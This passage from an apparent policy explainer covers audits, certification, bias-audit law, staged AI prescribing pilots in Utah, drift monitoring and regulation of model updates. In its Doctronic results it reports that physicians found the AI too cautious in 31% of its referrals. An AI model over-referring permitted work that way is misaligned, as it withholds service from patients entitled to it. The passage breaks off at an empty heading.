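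However, internal auditors work for the company whose product they judge, and outsiders may never see their report. SMACTR is also mainly a check before launch. The supplier could repeat it later, but would then need evidence from its customers.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical products, so the paper doesn't show whether audited products cause less harm. Such evidence is often missing in this field. Kuehnert and colleagues found that most responsible-AI tools lack any validation, and they warn that people may misuse such tools and gain a false sense of assurance.

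### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems. Such a system consists of an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for AI, including how it assesses risks and sets objectives. Before issuing a certificate, an outside certifier reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and samples records. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

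The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers, and it can leave out controls from the standard's annex if it justifies doing so. A certified supplier could therefore sell letter-sorting software that performs badly in language B. An auditor might object if the supplier had set a target for that language and ignored the results, but would have less reason to object if the supplier had never set one.

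A certificate is still useful to the department as a buyer, because it suggests that the supplier has someone responsible for monitoring and a procedure for handling complaints. The yearly audits also continue after release, unlike a single check before launch. The department would need separate evidence to find out whether the software works on its own letters.

Buyers should also distinguish a certificate from a mere reference to the standard. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that ISO 42001 is among the standards that inform its approach. Readers can't tell from that wording alone whether an outside auditor has checked anything.

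### Which duties can a test suite cover?

COMPL-AI, released in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, translates the EU AI Act into tests for language models. It derives technical requirements from six principles behind the Act and links them to existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For example, the principle of non-discrimination leads to a requirement that a model be free of bias, and a benchmark can test whether the model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The researchers ran the tests on 12 language models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety and fairness.

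They could not find a suitable benchmark for every requirement. The gaps included explainability and corrigibility, the ability of people to correct or stop a system. Other duties in the Act concern people and organisations, so no test of a model could cover them. For example, a benchmark can't show whether a provider analyses complaints after release or whether a deployer has given someone the authority to switch the system off.

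Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines technical tests with checks on a company's processes. It covers 11 principles but has technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight, the company answers questions about its processes and supplies documents as evidence. AI Verify can test explainability because its original tools were for conventional models that sort or predict from data, and software can estimate how much each input affected such a model's result. Language models are much harder to explain in that way, and Singapore later added a separate toolkit for testing them.

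AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark. The company gets a report, and someone else has to decide whether the results are good enough for a particular use.

Test suites are easy to repeat, so a department could run one whenever its supplier changed the model. The department would know from a changed score that something had happened, but it would learn less if the score stayed the same, because a fixed set of questions can't cover a new kind of letter and developers may have trained the model on public benchmark questions.

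### European harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support a law. CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a high-risk system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, although they can still show that it doesn't. This is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may use other methods, but they have to justify them without that presumption.

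The Act lets most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Without a standard, a provider has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and then judge its own product by that definition.

The standards are well behind schedule. The Commission first asked for them by April 2025, but the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment only that October. The same month, the two bodies agreed on measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it gave the "delayed preparation of standards" as one of its reasons, along with delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment. It found that these delays together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A provider that follows a draft gets no presumption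 of conformity from it.

For the period after release, prEN 18286 is the most relevant draft. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider's quality management system to include procedures for managing changes, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. The draft has much in common with ISO/IEC 42001, but the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 also serves the organisation's own objectives. Both standards deal with procedures, so following prEN 18286 could show that a provider has a way of monitoring its hiring software, but an authority would still need performance data to judge whether the software discriminates.

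### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

The law measures fairness with an "impact ratio". The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.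 This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law.

Local Law 144 has several parts of a testable requirement, including a measure, a yearly schedule and a responsible party, but it sets no threshold and requires no action after a bad result. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by publishing that number, although it might then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

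Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the published audits about four months after the law took effect. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. Then 155 student investigators searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

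| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not apply for the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, very few job seekers could have used the information as the law intended.

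### The law's scope

These figures don't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets this test. Two companies could use the same software to rank applicants, and only the one that admits to giving the ranking the most weight would need an audit.

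An employer without a published audit might therefore use no such tool or have decided that its tool is exempt. It might also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result or unaware of the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". It means that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

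The researchers recommend defining the scope by what the software does. A law could cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Employers would lose an incentive to rely less on the software, but outsiders could more easily check who has to comply.

### The measure

Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports, in which only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. The studies cover different periods, and the first figure counts ratios while the second counts audits. Reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios on average, so a small share of low ratios could be spread over many audits.

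A ratio above 0.8 can also hide a problem in several ways.

**Missing data.** In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognise that applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

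For tools that score applicants, the auditor reports how many people in each group score above the median, which may be far below the employer's cut-off for interviews. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top ten, eight of whom are men. The published ratio would be 1, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

Auditors may pool results from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can publish an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Auditors may also use test data if there are too few real results. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, some of which had little connection with real hiring. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random.

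Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Employers in the earlier study omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

It is also hard to tell whether a tool has improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier result. The reports often lacked a version number, so a better ratio could reflect fairer software, a different product or a different set of applicants. The researchers recommend a public archive run by the enforcing agency, with version numbers and the dates of the data.

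Employers may also publish mainly the good results. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study in which auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer. The fine for failing to publish is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, which may be less than the cost of a federal discrimination case. Because there is no threshold to meet, an employer with a poor ratio also gains little by revealing it.

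### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and a blog post by Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, summarise the findings. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but the two accounts agree on the main points.

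The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, but the staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and where companies had posted the results. The department had not used its formal workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so they may well have been among the most compliant, and the check couldn't detect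 companies that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used this power. If the Comptroller is right, the department relied on complaints partly by choice. The department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

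It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

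WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More inspections should lead to more published audits, but those audits would still use the same ratio and have the same gaps in their data.

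### Effects on discrimination

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that employers have to consider what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. But human recruiters can also discriminate, and the law doesn't require employers to publish an impact ratio for them. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for the software therefore can't tell whether a person would have been fairer.

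## What must be settled when a system goes live, and how is it checked in use?

New York's employers must check their hiring tools once a year. A department that sorts letters every day needs to notice faults much sooner, so it must decide before launch what it will monitor and who will respond. Activation, the handover into live service, consists mostly of such decisions.

### Five decisions at the handover

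The department with the letter-sorting software might settle them as follows.

| Decision | The department's answer |
|---|---|
| Who approves go-live? | The senior official responsible for the service, once the team that will run it agrees to take over |
| What counts as normal? | The mix of letters, the routing accuracy (92 per cent), the time a letter takes to reach a caseworker, and the gap between languages |
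| Which limits trigger action? | Accuracy below 88 per cent in a monthly sample; a gap between languages above 5 points; an unusual change in the mix of letters |
| Who receives the alarm? | The duty manager of the correspondence service, or a named deputy |
| Who may restrict or stop the software? | The duty manager may switch any type of letter to manual sorting at once; only the senior official may switch it back |

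In Chakraborty's version, data scientists also confirm the baseline, an assurance team signs off the handover, and the project team passes on a list of unusual cases to expect. The receiving team's agreement is probably the easiest part to skip, because a project team with a deadline wants to finish, and the people who will have to deal with the software's mistakes may not see it until launch day.

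A baseline describes what is normal, which may not be acceptable. If the software misroutes a fifth of the letters in language B from its first day, comparing later results with that day's won't reveal the problem. The department therefore needs some fixed limits, such as the 5-point gap, as well as limits relative to the baseline. It should also keep the original baseline when it records a new one, because accuracy could fall by a point a year without any yearly comparison looking wrong.

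Whoever receives an alarm needs the power to act on it. The department has made the software easier to stop than to restart, because a needless stop means a day of sorting by hand, while waiting for permission to stop may leave urgent letters in the wrong pile.

The power to stop the software also depends on spare staff. If the department moves its former letter sorters to other jobs a month after launch, nobody can take over when the software stops, and managers will be reluctant to stop it. The go-live approval should specify how long the department will keep enough people to sort letters by hand.

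### Trial running and limited release

The safest way to try the software on real letters is to run it beside existing practice. It sorts every incoming letter, but staff work as before without acting on its output. Engineers call this shadow running. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, reports that the payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models in this way to see where they diverge from the model in use.

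Suppose the software and the staff agree on 930 of 1,000 letters. A senior caseworker then judges the other 70 without knowing which choices were the software's, and finds the software right in 25, the staff right in 40 and both wrong in 5. The software made at least 45 mistakes and the staff at least 30. The true numbers could be higher, because both may have made the same mistake on some of the 930 letters where they agreed. The department knows how the software compares with the people it would replace, and has a baseline that it can revise after the first weeks of live service.

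A shadow run can't show how people behave once they depend on the software. To find that out, the department has to use the software for real, perhaps in one office or for a tenth of the letters. It should pick that tenth at random, because starting with the easiest letters would make the results look better than it can expect later.

The department can instead release the software widely but limit its independence. At first, a person approves each output before it takes effect. Later, they review outputs after they take effect, and eventually they check only a sample.

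### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Practising medicine normally requires a licence, so the state relaxed its rules for the company. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it refers anyone who needs something else to a clinician.

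ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | First 100 | Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | Four weeks |
| Review afterwards | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
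| Sampling | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

KSL's account differs slightly, putting about 500 further patients in the middle stage. To move on, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Companies can propose such targets, but the state's AI office and the relevant regulator must approve them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots leave close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and a company that misses a target does not advance.

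A sample of 100 patients is large enough to reveal a bad system but too small to confirm that a system is good. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89 to 98 per cent. A system with a true rate of 90 per cent would pass about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would fail more than a third of the time.

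The agreement rate also depends on what the physicians see. They review a prescription the AI has already written, and may approve a reasonable choice they wouldn't have made themselves. For some patients, they could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's. They could also examine cases in which the AI prescribed nothing, since agreement on prescriptions is weak evidence about wrongful refusals.

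Meeting the safety target is weak evidence that the system is ready to leave the first stage. Physicians approve everything beforehand, so a clean record reflects their work as well as the AI's. The number of patients is also small, so problems could be more common than the record suggests. If nothing goes wrong among *n* patients, the upper limit on the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or 3 per cent for 100 patients and 0.6 per cent for 500.

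The middle stage gives the first evidence on prescriptions that no physician approved in advance. Before moving to sample reviews, the state would want to know how often reviewers would have changed the treatment, and whether this varied between groups of patients. For example, analysis of face scans may work less well on some skin tones, and 500 patients might include few people from the groups most at risk. Eight weeks is also short for a treatment that often takes two or three months to work.

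Sampling finds rare errors more slowly than common ones. If Nolla issues 300 prescriptions a month and 1 per cent are wrong, a physician who reviews 30 of them each month has a 26 per cent chance of seeing an error in any one month and a 97 per cent chance over a year. The extra review of side effects and escalations helps only when a patient notices a problem or the AI detects one.

The targets that ABC News reports are all for moving to the next stage. The state can end a pilot at any time, but a plan for staged release should also say when a system should go back a stage. Without such a rule, officials who find a moderate problem may have to choose between ending the pilot and tolerating the problem.

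### When live results fall short of earlier tests

Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot and that it was "just a chance to do it live". Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, gives a reason for caution. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has recommended whether to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

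Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cited a study of 500 online urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. When the pilot became public, a state spokesperson also cited a match of more than 99 per cent, as Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported.

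Live agreement was lower. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months.

| The AI's decision | Share of requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | Agreed in 91% of cases; wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in 9% |
| Refer to a physician | 28% | Agreed in 69% of cases; thought the AI too cautious in 31% |

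In about 6.5 per cent of all requests (0.72 × 0.09), the AI would have renewed a prescription that the reviewing physician was not ready to renew. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, agreement rose to 97 per cent after a second physician looked at the cases, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between physicians.

The fall from 99.2 to 91 per cent shows that the earlier figure was a poor guide to live performance. It doesn't show that the software got worse, because choosing a treatment in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a long-term prescription is still safe, and the reviewers answered a different question. Utah allows applicants to submit evidence like the earlier figure. On the application form in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the state asks for any evidence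 that a product will work and gives academic literature and experience with similar products as examples.

Because physicians still had to authorise every renewal, the weaker result put few patients at risk. After about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

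The software company Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a study of about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital, in which the model scored only 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays.

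Utah has since tightened one of Doctronic's targets. Under the original plan, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The pilot covered 192 drugs, so 250 cases would average 1.3 per drug, and a good overall score could come almost entirely from a few common medicines. Now each group of drugs has to reach 250 prescriptions before it can move on.

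The pilot also shows why it matters who can stop a system. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). But the power to end the agreement early lies with the AI office and Doctronic, and the pilot continued. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office before approval.

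### Measuring drift with the population stability index

Once the letter-sorting software is running, the easiest thing to check is whether the incoming letters still resemble the baseline. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide the inputs into categories and add up, over all of them,

PSI = Σ (live share − baseline share) × ln(live share ÷ baseline share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A category contributes nothing if its share stays the same, and a positive amount if it rises or falls. Suppose the mix of letters moves from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

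| Type of letter | Baseline | Live | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 70% | 50% | −0.20 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.70) = 0.067 |
| Housing | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Children | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.069 |
| **Total** | | | **0.177, or about 0.18** |

Many teams treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.2 or 0.25 as a sign of a large change. Solozobov describes 0.2 as a common industry rule of thumb. Under that rule, the department would not raise an alarm here, even though letters about children have doubled.

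These cut-offs are not based on a theory of harm, and the result depends partly on how staff draw the categories. If they split the letters about children into school matters, which rise from 9 to 12 per cent, and children at risk, which rise from 1 to 8 per cent, the PSI for the same letters becomes 0.26, above both limits.

The meaning of a PSI value also depends on the number of letters. With three categories and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 2 divided by the number of live letters, which is 0.004 for 500 letters and 0.05 for 40. A value of 0.18 from 500 letters therefore almost certainly reflects a real change, even though it is below the usual limit. A small office could get much closer to the limit by chance than a large one.

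The department would do better to calculate the PSI for each ordinary week of the past year and set its limit at a value those weeks rarely exceeded. It should count letters about children at risk separately, because a delay there does serious damage even if there are few such letters. Even then, a high PSI shows only that the mix has changed. If the software handles housing letters well, more of them may do no harm. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for drift gave a highly significant result, but none of those results mattered in practice.

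### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitoring team rarely runs just one check. Suppose the department runs 20 independent checks each day, on accuracy, delays, types of letter and so on, and sets each limit so that it has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance that all 20 stay quiet when nothing is wrong is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

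1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent every day. The duty manager would have to deal with a false alarm nearly once in each five-day week, and might soon stop taking them seriously. Real checks often use the same letters and so overlap, which usually makes the figure somewhat lower.

The department could cut each check's false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent, which would lower the daily chance of any false alarm to about 1 per cent, but the checks would then miss more real faults. Alternatively, it could raise an alarm only when the same check fails two days running. This would delay alarms by a day and, if the days were independent, reduce the daily chance of a false alarm to about 0.2 per cent. The days often aren't independent, since a public holiday can distort the post for a week.

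The department can tolerate a day's delay in learning that the mix of routine letters has changed, but not in learning that the number of letters reaching the child protection team has suddenly dropped. It can send alerts about such a drop straight to the duty manager, accepting that some will be false, and collect less urgent alerts in a weekly summary.

### What changes in the inputs cannot reveal

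Some faults arise without any change in the inputs. Suppose the department moves housing appeals, which make up 5 per cent of its letters, to a different team, and nobody updates the software. The letters themselves have not changed, so the PSI stays at zero. But the software now sends every appeal to the wrong team, and its overall accuracy falls from 92 to about 87 per cent. Specialists call this concept drift, because the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed.

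Solozobov demonstrated the problem by adding artificial faults to the records of 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through Lending Club, a US lending company. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the model's scores and two measures of its confidence, without using data on whether borrowers repaid. The monitors responded strongly when the inputs changed, with the population stability index (PSI) for inputs rising by up to 1.84, but none moved in any period when only the relation between inputs and repayment changed.

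The second result follows from the design, because a monitor that doesn't use outcome data can't detect a change in outcomes alone. Still, it shows that a dashboard without alerts doesn't prove a model works. The experiment also found a problem with old baselines. Solozobov combined the monitors into one severity score and compared each period with a fixed starting point. In the later periods, ordinary changes in lending alone pushed the score to its maximum, so it could no longer distinguish faults from those changes, though the individual measures still could. Because all the faults were artificial, the experiment can't show how often each kind occurs in practice.

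### When correct answers arrive late or never

A bank may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and a lender 12 to 36 months to learn whether a customer repaid. Meanwhile, they can watch indirect signals. Solozobov lists seven kinds, including changes in the inputs and in the model's scores. The other five might look like this in the letter-sorting service.

| Signal | Example | What it can miss |
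|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | The software is unsure about more letters | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | A second model routes more letters differently | Mistakes that both models make |
| Workload | Caseworkers send more letters back | Slow changes within the normal range |
| Early outcomes | Complaints arrive in the first week | Harm that takes longer to appear |
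| Estimated answers | Another model guesses the right caseworker | Errors by that model, which can also drift |

Several weak signals together can justify a cautious response before anyone knows whether something is wrong. Solozobov's options range from more manual review and a more conservative policy to a committee review of the model or a return to an earlier version. The department could start by sending doubtful letters to a person, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

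Once outcomes are known, staff should match each one to the date and model version of the original decision. A default that a lender learns of in March 2028 may be on a loan approved using a model it used in 2026. If the lender counts that default in its March 2028 figures, it could attribute an old fault to the current model, or miss a new fault.

Some errors can't be found by waiting for outcomes, because a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and the department won't hear about every misrouted letter. The department can instead have caseworkers sort a blind random sample, as it does for the fairness check. With a sample of 50 letters a week, the margin of error on an accuracy of 92 per cent is about 8 points after one week and about 4 after four weeks. The department therefore set its limit at 88 per cent and checks it monthly. If the housing appeals were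 misrouted, this check would have a slightly better than even chance of triggering an alarm in the first month, and about a four in five chance within two months.

### Duties under Articles 26 and 72 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these tasks compulsory for high-risk systems, through Article 26 for deployers and Article 72 for providers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the duties in Article 26 without changing their wording, and it left the first two paragraphs of Article 72 as they were. A simple letter sorter may not count as high-risk, but software that helps decide who receives a benefit probably does.

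| Provision | Who must do what | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 26(1) | The deployer uses the system according to the provider's instructions | How detailed those instructions are about monitoring |
| 26(2) | The deployer assigns human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | How many people, and whether they can stop the system alone |
| 26(4) | The deployer ensures that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative | How to measure this, and how often |
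| 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, informs the provider | The measures, the limits and the frequency |
| 26(6) | The deployer keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Whether anyone has to analyse them |
| 72(1) | The provider sets up and documents a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks | What is proportionate |
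| 72(2) | The provider actively and systematically collects, documents and analyses performance data throughout the system's lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies | Which data, how often, and which result calls for action |

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must also suspend use of the system and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

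Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of most Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. Public authorities must check that any system the Act requires to be registered is in the EU's register, and may not use it if it is missing.

The only number in the table is the six-month period for keeping logs, which may be too short. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could not trace a default in the second year back to the original decision. The Act also calls for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which in lending should be much longer, but the lender has to work out how long.

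The provider's instructions largely determine how much monitoring a deployer has to do. Article 13 requires them to state the system's expected accuracy, the metric used to measure it, and what maintenance the system needs and how often. A deployer could use the accuracy figure as a starting point for its baseline, although the Utah results suggest checking it on local cases first. If the provider writes only "review performance regularly", the deployer has to set its own limits. Without them, it may not recognise when it has reason to suspend the system. The Commission's voluntary template covers providers' monitoring plans, and Article 26 provides no equivalent for deployers.

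## Which rules apply when a system is updated or keeps learning?

The baseline and alarm limits that a department sets at go-live describe one version of its software. A few months later, its staff may be using a newer version that the trial on old letters, the bias audit and the official approval did not cover. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) says that approval in medicine "was designed for a frozen artifact".

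Repeating the whole approval after every change would be slow and would discourage companies from fixing faults, but the first approval would soon become meaningless if regulators ignored changes. Under similar compromises in the United States (for medical devices) and the European Union (for high-risk AI), the provider describes future changes in advance and includes that plan in the first assessment. General-purpose models have no single use to plan around, so lawmakers and regulators use triggers to decide when a changed model counts as new.

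### Four kinds of change

People use the word "update" for changes that differ in who makes them and in whether anyone can test the result first.

| Change | Example in the letter-sorting service | Why it is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous learning from use | The software adjusts itself each time a caseworker redirects a letter | Nobody has a finished version to test before staff rely on it |
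| Periodic retraining | The supplier retrains the model every three months on recent letters | The new version may do better overall but worse on rare letters |
| Supplier update | The company behind the underlying language model replaces it | The department, and even its own supplier, may not know |
| New instructions or tools | The department rewrites the software's standing instructions or connects it to the benefits database | The model is the same, so staff may not think of this as a change |

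Continuous learning is the hardest case for a regulator, but it is rare in regulated medicine. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, manufacturers generally lock their AI devices after authorisation and release changes as controlled updates. An ordinary office is more likely to encounter the last two kinds. If someone adds "treat complaints about staff as routine" to the letter sorter's instructions, that sentence could change how more letters are sorted than a full retraining would.

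The department can't compare two versions unless it can tell them apart, so the version number should cover the instructions, the connected tools and any documents the software searches, as well as the model.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The predetermined change control plan for US medical devices is the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the exemption from a new application applies only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

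The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three parts as its December 2024 version. The table applies them to an imaginary product that assesses photographs of skin lesions.

| Part | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer plans to make | Retrain the model up to twice a year; accept photographs from two more cameras |
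| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, validate and release those changes | Which clinics will supply photographs, and what score a new version needs |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Retraining may help patients with dark skin but harm results for others, so test each group separately |

The protocol has four elements:

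- **Data management:** how the manufacturer collects data and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what prompts a retraining.
- **Performance evaluation:** the tests, the measures and the results a new version must achieve.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version reaches users, and how they find out about it.

The manufacturer should also link each planned change to the part of the protocol that will test it. Otherwise, a company could promise to support new cameras and then test the new version only on photographs from the old ones.

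According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, a plan can cover new types of input, retraining, a different model architecture and even slight adaptations of the intended use. For any change outside the plan, the manufacturer must follow the ordinary rules, which may mean a new application.

The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The limits in an authorised plan are much firmer, because a manufacturer that departs from them loses the exemption. The plan is therefore one of the clearest examples of a testable requirement after release. The manufacturer chooses the measure and the threshold, but the FDA reviews them before anyone knows how the next version will perform.

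### Uptake and content of the plans

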